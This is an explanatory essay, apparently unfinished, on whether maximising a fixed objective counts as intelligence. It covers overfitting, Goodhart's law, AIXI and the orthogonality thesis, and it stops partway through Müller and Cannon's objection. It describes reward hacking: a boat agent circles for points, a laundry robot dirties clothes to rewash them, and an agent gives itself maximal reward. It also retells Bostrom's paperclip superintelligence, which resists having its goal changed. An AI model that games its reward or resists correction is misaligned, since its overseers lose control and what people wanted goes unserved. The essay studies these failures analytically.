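# Whether maximising a fixed objective is a sign of intelligence, and what overfitting and generalisation have to do with it

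## What a fixed objective, overfitting and generalisation are

Most of modern artificial intelligence relies on optimisation. People specify a quantity, called the objective, such as the share of photographs a program labels correctly or the points it scores in a game, and a computer searches for whatever makes that quantity as large as possible. Minimising a quantity, such as an error rate, is the same as maximising its negative. Philosophers and economists call an objective a utility function when it ranks whole outcomes, and machine-learning researchers call it a reward when the program collects it step by step. A fixed-objective maximiser is a program that picks whatever scores highest on one objective and never revises that objective.

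People disagree about such programs partly because they treat three separate questions as one. The first is whether pursuing one unchanging quantity shows intelligence. The second is whether it is useful, given that strong optimisation often raises the score without improving what the score is meant to measure. The third is whether anyone could build a powerful program of this sort, and whether it would be dangerous.

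A program trained on a video game shows that whether a system is intelligent, useful, possible to build or dangerous are separate questions. CoastRunners is a boat race that awards points at checkpoints along the way. An agent (a program that acts in an environment) trained on those points learned to circle endlessly, collecting them, and never finished the race. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) treats it as the standard illustration of an objective gone wrong. The agent was good at scoring in a way its designers had not intended. Skill at finding means to a given goal, without judging the goal, is called instrumental intelligence. Whether the agent was intelligent in a broader sense depends on the definition. Some researchers measure intelligence by the reward a system earns across a huge range of environments, others by how efficiently it learns new tasks, and one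 boat game tests neither. The agent was useless as a racer and clearly possible to build. It was harmless because it could steer only a boat on a screen. If it steered a real boat, it would be dangerous, but the other answers would stay the same.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. If he is right, the silliness of circling for points is not evidence that a program with that goal is weak.

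### Constraints, and what training leaves behind

A maximiser can be limited by side constraints, which are rules that exclude some actions however much they would raise the objective. For example, a route planner might minimise delivery time but be forbidden to use pedestrian streets. If a ten-minute penalty replaces the ban, the planner will use a pedestrian street whenever doing so saves more than ten minutes, because the penalty is now part of the objective and is weighed against the time saved. Under the ban, no time saving would allow the planner to use the street, but a ban excludes only the actions its wording covers.

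A second complication matters more for systems that learn. Training adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its outputs score well on the objective, but it does not write the objective into the network as a goal. Maier and colleagues call the belief that a trained model satisfies its training objective the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, and they find it even in the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, the branch of the field that trains programs on rewards. Their counterexample is a vision model trained to recognise insects in natural photographs. Insects in such photographs usually sit on leaves, so although the objective rewards only correct labels, the model partly learns to detect leaves, and it can fail when an insect appears against an unusual background.

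This kind of difference between the situations a system meets in training and those it meets in use is called a distribution shift. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills after the shift but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. So a program trained to maximise some quantity does not necessarily maximise that quantity, or anything at all.

### Ten points and three curves

A learner generalises when it performs well on cases outside its training data. It overfits when it improves on the training data, or on the measure used for training, but stays the same or gets worse on what that data or measure is meant to represent.

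For example, in *Too much efficiency makes everything worse*, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2022) fitted three models to the same ten points. Each model is a curve that predicts a number y from a number x. The curve is a weighted sum of fixed, randomly chosen shapes, and the weights are the model's parameters. The model with 4 parameters cannot pass through all ten points, but it runs smoothly near them. The model with 10,000 parameters passes through every point and joins them smoothly. The model with 10 parameters also passes through every point, but it swings so wildly between them that its prediction for a new x would be extremely poor.

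The middle model fails worst because it has only as many weights as there are points. Ten points impose ten equations on the weights, and with ten weights there is, in general, exactly one solution, which leaves no freedom to make the curve smooth. If the points contain even a little noise, the weights have to take large values that cancel out at the ten points and nowhere else. With 10,000 weights there are infinitely many exact solutions, so the result depends on which one the training procedure reaches. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that in linear models like these, gradient descent (repeated small steps that reduce the error), started from weights near zero, ends at the solution with the smallest weights. For a very similar ten-point problem, *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) reports that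 a scaled measure of the weights' overall size was about 695 for a model with 40 weights and about 159 for one with 4,000.

The textbook view was that error on new data follows a U-shaped curve as models grow, falling while they are too simple and rising once they start to fit noise. Belkin and colleagues extended the curve to larger models. On 10,000 images of handwritten digits, test error peaked when the model had 10,000 features, where it had no predictive ability, and then fell below the bottom of the U as the model grew further. They named this pattern double descent. The AI company OpenAI found the same peak in several kinds of modern network, at the size where a model could only just fit its training data. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that the pattern is not peculiar to neural networks, tracing it back to at least 1989 and reproducing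 it with linear models. He contends that parameter count is a poor measure of complexity, and that large models do well because training favours simple solutions among the many that fit. A perfect score on the training data is therefore not, by itself, a sign of overfitting, though larger models do not always generalise better.

### Where a learner's error comes from

In 2007 Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, gave a useful way of taking a learner's failure apart. Write E for a predictor's average error over all the cases it could meet, and compare the predictor that training returns with the best one possible. The excess error is then a sum of three differences:

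- approximation error: E(best in the family) − E(best possible)
- estimation error: E(best on the sample) − E(best in the family)
- optimisation error: E(the one returned) − E(best on the sample)

Approximation error occurs when the family of models is too limited to contain the right answer, as with the curve that has only 4 parameters. Estimation error comes from learning from a finite sample, because the model that looks best on ten points is seldom the best overall. This error is very large for the 10-parameter curve. Optimisation error comes from stopping the search before finding the model that best fits the sample.

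That last term is relevant to whether maximising is useful. The error on the sample only approximates E, so Bottou and Bousquet see little point in minimising it to many decimal places. They compared four training algorithms under a limit on computing time. The stochastic ones, which update the model after looking at a single random example, were the worst at minimising the sample error but performed best on new data. Their steps are rough but take little computation, which leaves time for more examples. This result shows that exact maximisation can waste effort, but not that it does harm.

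Searching harder for the model that is best on the sample can also do harm. That model need not be best on new cases, so a search that stops short of it can return one that does better on them, which makes the optimisation error negative. Maier and colleagues, who use the same decomposition, list all three terms as zero or more, which is right for approximation and estimation error but not for optimisation error.

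All three terms compare the trained model with the best possible score on the chosen objective, so they don't measure whether that objective was the right one. With unlimited play, an unlimited network and a flawless search, all three errors would vanish, but the boat agent would still go round in circles if circling scored highest. This problem is called misspecification. The objective was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people wanted, and circling scored higher on it than winning did.

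*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines misspecification fairly exactly, as any case in which the proxy fails to preserve the true objective's order of preference. Doubling every reward is harmless because the order stays the same, but putting even one bad outcome above a good one is misspecification. A system is reward hacking when it scores highly on the reward in a way its designers did not intend.

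A learner can fit a finite sample too closely, or it can fit the wrong objective perfectly. Both can produce a high score and a bad result, but they need different remedies. More data of the same kind reduces estimation error but does not correct a misspecified objective. The usual check for overfitting is to score the learner on examples held back from training. This detects the problem with the 10-parameter curve, but it would miss the problem with the boat if the held-out races awarded points by the same rule.

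### Overfitting as a case of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is best known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's words: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Sohl-Dickstein argues that overfitting is an instance of it. Suppose the goal is a program that labels new images accurately. The researcher may not train on the test images, so they train on other images as a proxy. Accuracy changes in jumps as labels flip, which makes it unsuitable for gradient-based training, so the researcher replaces it with a smoother formula, which is also a proxy. At first, accuracy on new images improves along with the proxy. Once training has exploited what they have in common, accuracy stalls while the proxy keeps improving.

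Then the goal often gets worse. Sohl-Dickstein calls this the strong version of Goodhart's law, which says that if people optimise a measure effectively, "then the thing it is designed to measure will grow worse". He distinguishes this from overfitting, which means only that the proxy has improved more than the goal. In the strong version, the goal ends up worse than if nobody had optimised anything. He thinks the same thing happens well outside machine learning, such as when schools teach to standardised tests or researchers are paid per publication.

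The argument moves from the sample to the objective, which were distinguished above, so one might object that it blurs two different failures. I would claim only that in both cases people optimise a stand-in past the point where it tracks the goal, though the causes and the cures can still differ.

Sohl-Dickstein calls his social examples "possibly facile" and says the analogy is useful only if remedies from machine learning turn out to work elsewhere. He concedes that his general statement glosses over large differences between small, just-sufficient and very large models. A gap opens between proxy and goal because the top scorer on an imperfect measure tends to have a score that overstates how well it serves the goal, but he notes that this does not explain why results on the goal should get worse. For that decline, he points to the mechanism in the ten-point example, where a model is only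 just able to fit its task, and adds that this mechanism is not fully understood. Making a model much bigger often cures overfitting, but this remedy does not carry over to institutions. He calls making an institution better at pursuing the wrong goal a "terrible idea".

Later mathematical work suggests that the strong version of Goodhart's law tends to hold only under certain conditions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as the goal plus an error, M = G + ξ, and ask what happens to G among the options with the highest M. An option can score highest because it is good or because it is badly mismeasured, so the answer depends on whether extreme values of the goal or of the error are more common. If the goal and the error are independent and both follow a normal distribution, G keeps rising with M. Majka and El-Mhamdi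 (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case benign. By their formula, if the error's variance is a quarter of the goal's, G rises by about 0.8 points for each extra point of M. If the goal has an upper limit and the errors follow an exponential distribution, G levels off, and further optimisation is useless but not harmful.

Selecting strictly on a measure becomes risky when huge errors are more common than huge merit. For such errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb is that a measure with a 0.9 correlation with the goal justifies picking roughly the top half of the options and no stricter selection, while safely picking the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors are independent of the goal, though, selecting on the measure cannot leave the expected goal lower than no selection would, because a better option always has at least as good a chance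 of a high score. The outcome Sohl-Dickstein describes therefore requires errors that depend on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the largest errors occur mainly where the goal is low, and the expected goal falls towards its minimum as the measure rises. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports experiments across a wide range of environments in which true performance often, though not always, declined past some critical point.

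### Regularisation and early stopping

Regularisation, one of machine learning's two standard defences against overfitting, is any penalty or limit that keeps a learner from fitting its training objective too closely. Wilson's example is a polynomial with powers of x up to the fifteenth, under a penalty that grows with the power. The penalty favours low powers, so the model fits a line if the data lie on one, and bends only as far as the data require. On three test problems, this model did as well as or better than both a second-order polynomial and an unpenalised fifteenth-order one at every sample size he tried.

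Early stopping means ending optimisation before the training objective reaches its best value. Usually, the researcher watches the error on held-out examples and stops when it begins to rise, even though the training error is still falling. Sohl-Dickstein considers it the most effective single tool against catastrophic overfitting. However, it can end training too soon. In some of OpenAI's experiments the test error rose and then fell again with longer training, so stopping at the first rise would have missed the later improvement. The two defences together probably explain why practitioners seldom meet the double-descent peak. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, note that the peak generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size.

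These defences depart from pure maximisation to different degrees. A learner with a penalty term still maximises a fixed quantity, the fit minus the penalty, so regularisation amounts to choosing a better objective. Early stopping deliberately ends training before the objective reaches its maximum.

Early stopping also requires a second measure that is closer to the goal than the objective is. For a curve, a few held-out data points are enough, and for the boat, someone could check whether it finishes the race. When the goal is what people want in general, there may be no such measure. Maier and colleagues infer that nobody can know in advance at what point further optimisation becomes harmful, so they call for a limit on optimisation. They also suggest that the strong form of Goodhart's law is the plausible default for general-purpose systems, because a proxy for human preferences leaves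 so many things unconstrained. This is a judgement about how the errors are distributed, and they acknowledge that nobody can observe that distribution.

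## AIXI and intelligence as reward across all environments

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Legg and Hutter made the strongest case that maximising is intelligence. They defined intelligence as the ability to earn reward in many different settings, and they identified the agent that would earn the most. That agent, which Hutter had named AIXI, never changes its objective. If their definition is right, the most intelligent agent possible maximises a fixed objective. The theory has less bearing on usefulness, because it takes the reward as given.

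### From a sentence to a formula

Legg and Hutter started from ten definitions of human intelligence, mostly by psychologists. In nearly all of them, a person deals with partly unknown surroundings, learns from experience and succeeds or fails at something. Legg and Hutter condensed these definitions into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

To express their definition of intelligence mathematically, Legg and Hutter needed a way to give the agent a goal. Building one in would limit each agent to that goal, and explaining it in words would work only for agents that understand language. They chose a reward, a number between 0 and 1 that the environment sends with each observation. The agent's goal is fixed in the narrow sense that it always tries to collect as much reward as possible, but it varies in a broader sense because one environment may reward winning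 a game and another solving a puzzle. They compare this to training an animal, which may always want treats but has to learn new tricks to get them.

Their formula for the intelligence of an agent is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that takes everything seen so far and picks the next action.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward. E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
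- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short loop can print them, while an irregular string of the same length almost always needs a very long program.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of program.
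- Υ (upsilon) is the weighted total, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence.

Suppose there were only three environments, with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that scores 1 in the first and 0 in the others has a weighted total of 0.5. A generalist that scores 0.6 in all three has a total of 0.6 × 0.875 = 0.525, so it ranks higher even though the specialist does better in the first environment.

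The specialist comes close only because its one environment is the simplest. If it had mastered only the third, it would score 0.125. Real tasks take far more than three bits to describe, so pursuing one fixed goal in one setting adds almost nothing to a program's score. If the shortest description of chess took 1,000 bits, perfect chess would add at most 2^(−1000). Legg and Hutter accordingly rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, very low. They place it below a crude learner that records which actions brought reward, repeats the best of them 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. They argue that a change in the rules of chess would make Deep Blue useless until people reprogrammed it, whereas Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player.

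Planning also raises the score. In one of their examples, an agent at the foot of a playground slide can rest for a small reward or climb for none. After climbing, it slides down for a larger reward. Over two turns, climbing and sliding earns about five times as much as resting. An agent that considers only the next reward will rest, apart from the occasional random move, while one that looks two turns ahead will climb.

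The formula measures how well an agent earns the reward each environment offers, so a very capable program with a built-in goal of its own can get a low score. Suppose the program's only goal is to print the digits of pi. In an environment that rewards winning at chess, it would ignore the reward and score badly, even if it could have worked out how to win. A low score therefore does not prove that a program with a different goal lacks ability.

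### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in. At each turn it does the following:

1. It considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards, and gives a program of n bits the weight 2^(−n).
2. It discards every program that contradicts what it has seen so far.
3. For each possible course of action, it uses the remaining programs to predict future rewards, and averages the predictions by weight.
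4. It takes the first step of the course with the highest average, observes the result and starts again.

For example, suppose AIXI faces a red button and a green one, and only two programs fit its experience. The first has weight 1/4 and rewards only red, while the second has weight 1/16 and rewards only green. The first has four times the weight, so AIXI gives it a probability of 80% and presses red. If no reward comes, it discards that program and presses green next time. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains that AIXI learns through this elimination. Because AIXI plans over its whole future, it will also give up some reward now to learn something that brings more reward later.

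AIXI makes the best bet given the evidence, but it can still fail. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player who answers "Yes" gets the note, so after a dozen rounds an intelligent player keeps saying it. The player doesn't know that the man will shoot anyone who says "Yes" in round 13. Someone who hadn't noticed the pattern might say "No" and survive, but only by luck. Averaging over many environments is meant to keep such luck from counting as intelligence.

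No agent can have a higher Υ than AIXI, but this is true almost by definition. AIXI maximises expected reward in a weighted mixture of all environments, which equals the weighted sum of rewards over those environments that Υ measures. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves this equivalence and calls a closely related result unsurprising because of it. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that they derived their measure from Hutter's earlier ranking of agents, which he had built to reflect AIXI's equations.

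The theorem is therefore no reason to accept the definition if one doubts that intelligence is the ability to earn reward. Support for the definition has to come from the psychologists' definitions, and none of the ten requires a maximum. They include learning, adapting and solving new problems. An agent with 90% of AIXI's score would be nearly as intelligent by the formula, whether or not it maximised anything.

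### Simplicity as a guard against overfitting

Intelligence tests often ask for the next number in a series such as 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10. Legg and Hutter point out that the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, but gives 58 when k is 5. The long formula is like the 10-parameter curve described earlier, which passed through every point and predicted badly in between.

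AIXI keeps both rules, but if the long formula needs a program 20 bits longer, it gets about a millionth of the weight of "add 2". The mathematician Ray Solomonoff introduced this weighting for prediction. It is a form of regularisation, since each extra bit lowers a rule's weight. Complicated explanations are still possible. If the next number is 58, AIXI discards "add 2" and the long formula gains weight.

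Bennett (2023) notes in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* that when Solomonoff's method uses this weighting to predict a sequence of zeros and ones that follows a fixed rule, its total number of mistakes is at most a multiple of the rule's complexity. So maximising as hard as possible need not lead to overfitting if the maximiser weights its explanations properly.

However, the guard works only against errors that come from limited data, not against a bad proxy, so AIXI would also circle for points in the CoastRunners boat race. Legg and Hutter describe a more extreme case, in which an agent controls its own reward. A perfect agent would give itself the maximum reward for ever, which they compare to a person taking drugs. They avoid the problem by assuming that the reward comes from outside the agent.

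### Optimisation power in bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a different way to measure how well something pursues a goal. His method is to rank all possible outcomes by preference and find what share of them are at least as good as the one achieved. A smaller share means greater optimisation power, which is the base-2 logarithm of 1 divided by the share. If there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes and an agent gets the best one, the share is 1/1,024 and the power is 10 bits. Getting the second-best outcome would be 9 bits.

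The measure requires only a ranking, so we can use it to compare agents that want different things. We can't compare average utilities across agents because, as Yudkowsky explains in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, adding 3 to every utility or multiplying them all by 5 leaves the preferences they describe unchanged. Legg and Hutter avoid this problem by fixing the scale of reward for all agents.

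Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization" and does not think that bits alone measure it. He includes efficiency because of natural selection, which has produced eyes and wings but took billions of years and an immense number of trials. He thinks human engineers with as much time and as many experiments would do far better, so a measure that ignored resources would overrate evolution.

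*How difficult is Artificial Intelligence?* (2008) quotes examples of his that best show the reason for adding breadth. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can do the other's job, whereas a person can watch both and build a dam with a honeycomb structure. A tiger follows its prey through every dodge, but it cannot deal with a threat like poisoned meat.

Efficiency has proved hard to define. Yudkowsky first suggested dividing optimisation power by the resources used. The economist Robin Hanson objected that this made little sense, and Yudkowsky agreed that it was "handwaving". If one mind achieves 40 bits of optimisation with a trillion calculations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion, the ratio is the same, but the second may be much better designed. He concluded that he might have to settle for a partial ranking, in which one mind ranks above another if it does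 better with the same resources.

The score in bits also measures only how rare a success is, so it can be a poor guide to how much thought a task takes. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post compared two tasks that both require an output of 10 million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ, which leaves two solutions, all ones or all zeros, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the output must be a pleasant song in MP3 format. Far more outputs qualify, so success scores fewer bits, but the task is much harder than the first, which a few lines of code can solve. Yudkowsky replied that the first task would be harder for someone who could only try random outputs and be told whether they were right. It looks easy to people because they see the short program at once.

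Legg and Hutter deliberately leave efficiency out of their definition of intelligence. The philosopher Ned Block had imagined a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up every reply in a giant table. Legg and Hutter answer that if such a machine did well across a huge range of environments, they would not care how it worked. Bennett thinks a table shows why accuracy is the wrong test. A table can be accurate if it contains every case, so he instead measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns to handle new ones. The computer scientists François Chollet and Pei Wang base rival definitions on related ideas.

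### A golden wand and a dictator

A magic wand that turns everything it touches to gold gets its result in every setting, but nobody would call it intelligent. By Yudkowsky's measure, each touch scores an enormous number of bits, because a random rearrangement of a chair's matter would almost never produce gold. The wand also seems efficient, so only the requirement of breadth excludes it. Legg and Hutter's formula excludes it too, since the wand does not respond to rewards and earns them only in environments that happen to reward making gold.

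Critics of these definitions use the wand to argue that a program with a single goal is just as narrow. The usual reply is that a program's goal is different from its abilities. The wand produces one result by one method, while a program whose only goal was to get gold might have to learn chemistry, raise money and negotiate with mine owners. The critics answer that this assumes the point in dispute, that a program with one rigid goal would acquire such skills.

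AIXI shows that a single objective is logically compatible with very broad ability, because it has one objective and by definition learns whatever skills bring reward in any computable world. AIXI leaves open whether a program that people could build would be like this, and whether a truly intelligent one would question its goal.

A second objection is that achieving goals is a sign of power, not intelligence. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) reports that he once defined intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do. Someone pointed out that this would make heads of government the most intelligent people alive. Patel now accepts the objection, and adds that the definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. He argues that power comes mostly from authority and trust, which make other people cooperate. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure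 steam engine and died poor, but a country with many people like him built an empire.

This is a good objection to the one-sentence definition, but it largely doesn't apply to the formula. An agent in the formula is only a rule for choosing actions, so an army or a loyal party belongs to the environment. Stalin's score would depend on how he did in every computable environment, including all those where nobody obeyed him. Yudkowsky's version can treat obedient officials as a resource and count them against the dictator, but Yudkowsky can't say by how much without an agreed way to measure resources. But people judge one another by success in the actual world, where ability and position are mixed together, and neither theory offers a practical way to separate them.

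Patel also expects the danger to come from automated firms outcompeting people in ordinary commercial ways, which he thinks is more likely than a single AI outwitting everyone. He does not deny that an AI could seek power, but notes that training on tasks such as coding does not select strongly for the skills needed to gain it. One reader replied that these skills are divided among different people, whereas an AI could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's and run as thousands of cooperating copies. If so, the weak correlation between intelligence and power in individual humans is poor evidence about AI.

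### No free lunch, and the choice of weights

David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 no-free-lunch theorems for optimisation show that all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight. Similarly, if every sequence of zeros and ones is equally likely, any method of guessing the next digit will be right half the time, because past digits carry no information about the next one. Some critics concluded that universal intelligence is impossible.

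Legg and Hutter reply that their formula gives more weight to simple environments, which have patterns that an agent can learn. The reply is correct, but it makes the results depend on the weights. An agent that scores well on this formula will do well in practice only if the world resembles the environments that are weighted most heavily.

AIXI may also do worse than an agent that starts with knowledge of the world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of a self-driving car. AIXI would be a terrible driver at first because it would know nothing about roads, while Google's driving system would do badly at almost everything else. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* suggests that humans would score very low on AIXI's scale, since they would be hopeless at predicting a complicated program picked at random. Legg and Hutter concede that humans might not score much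 higher than some learning algorithms.

The weights depend on the reference machine, the computer used to measure program length. A program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. If a change of machine makes the specialist's environment two bits longer to describe, its weight falls from 1/2 to 1/8, and the specialist's score drops from 0.5 to 0.125 although its behaviour is the same. A different change can reverse the ranking. If the first environment keeps its weight of 1/2 but the other two fall to 1/8 and 1/16, the generalist scores about 0.41, less than the specialist's 0.5.

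Legg and Hutter (2006) had already listed this as a weakness in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*. They expected that switching between simple reference machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents, and suggested limiting the machine's complexity. Leike and Hutter (2015) later published a much more damaging result in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They showed that some reference machines make AIXI misbehave drastically, and concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

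The trouble arises because AIXI's actions affect what it observes. Solomonoff's method only predicts, so new data keep arriving whatever it expects, and a bad choice of machine causes only a limited number of extra mistakes. An agent that acts can avoid the evidence that would correct it. For example, suppose that on some machine the shortest program describes a world in which any movement leads to zero reward for ever, while standing still earns a little. AIXI would stand still and never test this belief, and standing still would count as highly intelligent on that machine.

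Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no agent can beat it in one environment without doing worse in another. Leike and Hutter showed that every agent is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, even one that acts at random, so the property does not set AIXI apart. They still think AIXI may serve as a gold standard, but only relative to a chosen machine.

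Bennett sees this as a symptom of a wider mistake he calls computational dualism. Researchers describe an intelligent program as if it were separate from the hardware that runs it, much as Descartes separated mind from body. But what a program achieves depends on the machine that interprets it, so a claim about the program alone cannot be objective. Bennett instead describes the agent as part of its environment. He also replaces the preference for simple rules with a preference for weak ones, meaning rules that fit the known cases and otherwise allow as many outcomes as possible.

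He proves that no other preference learns from fewer examples, but the proof assumes that all tasks are equally likely, the kind of assumption Legg and Hutter avoid. His upper limit on intelligence also holds only for a fixed vocabulary for describing the tasks, so he probably hasn't removed the element of choice. Defenders of the formula can still say that ordinary, simple reference machines give sensible rankings, but they need an argument for why those are the right machines.

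### What computers can do with the idea

Nobody can run AIXI, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Even if one could, working out every possible future would be infeasible. The formula for Υ also uses Kolmogorov complexity, so it can't be computed in general either. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a practical test. For example, mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any regularity, and they can check for many regularities but not all of them.

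One way forward is to replace Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that also counts running time and can therefore be computed. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test does this for series puzzles such as a, d, g, j, which has a complexity of 9 and continues with m. Researchers have given the test to people, with plausible results. Legg and Hutter mainly criticise it for testing only prediction, without requiring the test-taker to act.

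Hutter described a computable version of AIXI, called AIXItl, that considers only programs up to a set length and running time, but each extra bit of permitted length doubles the computation. In 2011 a team that included Hutter built a more practical approximation, MC-AIXI, which uses a restricted family of predictors and samples possible futures at random instead of examining them all. Without being told the rules, it learned small games such as tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only part of the maze.

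These results show that people can build programs based on AIXI, though only for small problems so far. They are weak evidence about whether maximisers are dangerous. A maximiser far less capable than AIXI could still do harm, so AIXI's uncomputability is no reassurance.

### Whether reward is enough

Legg and Hutter proposed a way to measure intelligence. In 2021 David Silver and colleagues went further with a hypothesis about how it arises, which they called "reward is enough". It holds that maximising reward in a rich enough environment is sufficient to produce intelligence. An animal that must find food in a changing forest needs sight, memory and planning, and on this view it would develop them all because they help it find food.

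One reply is that training on a reward tends to produce specialists. Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues argue in *Agent-centric learning* (2025) that an agent trained for one task often struggles with new ones, and that even an agent rewarded for curiosity can overfit to the world it explores. Silver and colleagues can answer that such worlds were not rich enough. They may be right, but unless they say in advance how rich a world must be, no failure could count against their hypothesis.

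Zhou and colleagues also object that some goals cannot be written as a reward. Suppose an agent passes through two rooms and can turn left or right in each. Its designer would accept two lefts or two rights, but not one of each. If the reward depends only on the current room and turn, the two good routes can tie for best only if left and right earn the same reward in each room, and then the mixed routes tie as well. The objection is sound for rewards of this kind, but it does not affect Legg and Hutter, whose environments can base a reward on everything that has happened so far, including the turn in the first room.

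Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, rejects reward maximisation as a definition of intelligence. One of his examples is a laundry robot that is rewarded for cleaning clothes, so it dirties clean ones to wash them again. He thinks such disregard for everything except the reward is far from what people mean by intelligence. But the robot, like the boat agent, shows instrumental intelligence, so the example is better evidence that the robot would be useless than that it is unintelligent.

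Chen's objection about measurement is stronger. In a puzzle game, a program may aim only for a high score while a human player gives up points to have more fun, so their scores don't show which is better at achieving its goal. People also have several needs that cannot replace one another, such as food and sleep, and he doubts that a single reward describes them.

Zhou and colleagues propose that an agent should instead build up a store of knowledge that it can adapt in many predictable ways. In their example, a program that has learned to play simple tunes combines its routines into new ones for unfamiliar tunes. However, the program chooses which routines to keep by maximising a numerical measure of how adaptable its store is, so the agent still has a fixed objective, though a different one.

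## The paperclip maximiser and the ability to question a goal

AIXI can learn any skill that brings reward, but it cannot evaluate whether the reward is worth having. Philosophers disagree about whether such a mind would lack something essential to intelligence, and they usually argue about it using a thought experiment.

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. A superintelligence is a mind that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. In the story, well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It resists every attempt to change its goal. People die because the goal gives their lives no weight, not because the machine is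 hostile to them.

The story challenges the common assumption that a mind clever enough to take over the world would also be clever enough to see that paperclips aren't worth it. It is not evidence that anyone could build a paperclip maximiser.

### The orthogonality thesis

The general claim behind the story is the orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states that "more or less any level of intelligence" can "in principle be combined with more or less any final goal". A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is only a means to something else. A highly intelligent agent could in principle have counting the grains of sand on Boracay as its only final goal.

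Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Much of the thesis follows from this definition, because a method for finding plans works whatever the plans are for. Route-finding software, for example, can find the fastest way to a hospital or a rubbish dump.

The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also covers only what is logically possible. Bostrom says it does not follow that engineers could easily give a superintelligence any goal they liked, though he suspects that a goal of calculating digits of pi would be easier to build in than human values.

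The thesis allows that a paperclip maximiser might be irrational. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a man who cares about all his future pains and pleasures except those that fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but points out that the man could still be excellent at planning, and would then be intelligent in the sense the thesis uses.

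David Hume held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If he was right, nothing the machine learned about human suffering would be enough to stop it. But the thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view. Even if some beliefs do motivate people by themselves, a machine might have a standing desire strong enough to override them, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs.

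### Müller and Cannon's objection

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard case for human extinction by AI uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. They reconstruct it as follows:

1. People could realistically build a superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
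3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise requires general intelligence, the kind people have, because its supporters describe superintelligence as exceeding human performance in virtually every field. The second requires only instrumental intelligence, the skill in Bostrom's definition. Because the meaning changes, the two premises can't be combined into a valid argument.

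The obvious repair is to use one meaning throughout. Müller and Cannon try general intelligence first and find that the second premise becomes doubtful. People can reflect on their goals, so someone brought up to count grains of sand might decide that there are better ways to spend a life. A mind that far exceeds ours should be able to do the same. Anyone who thinks it would keep its goal has four options:

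- Intelligent agents cannot reflect on their goals.
- They can, but they would not do so.
- They would reflect, but never revise their goals.
- They would revise their goals, but not act on the new ones.

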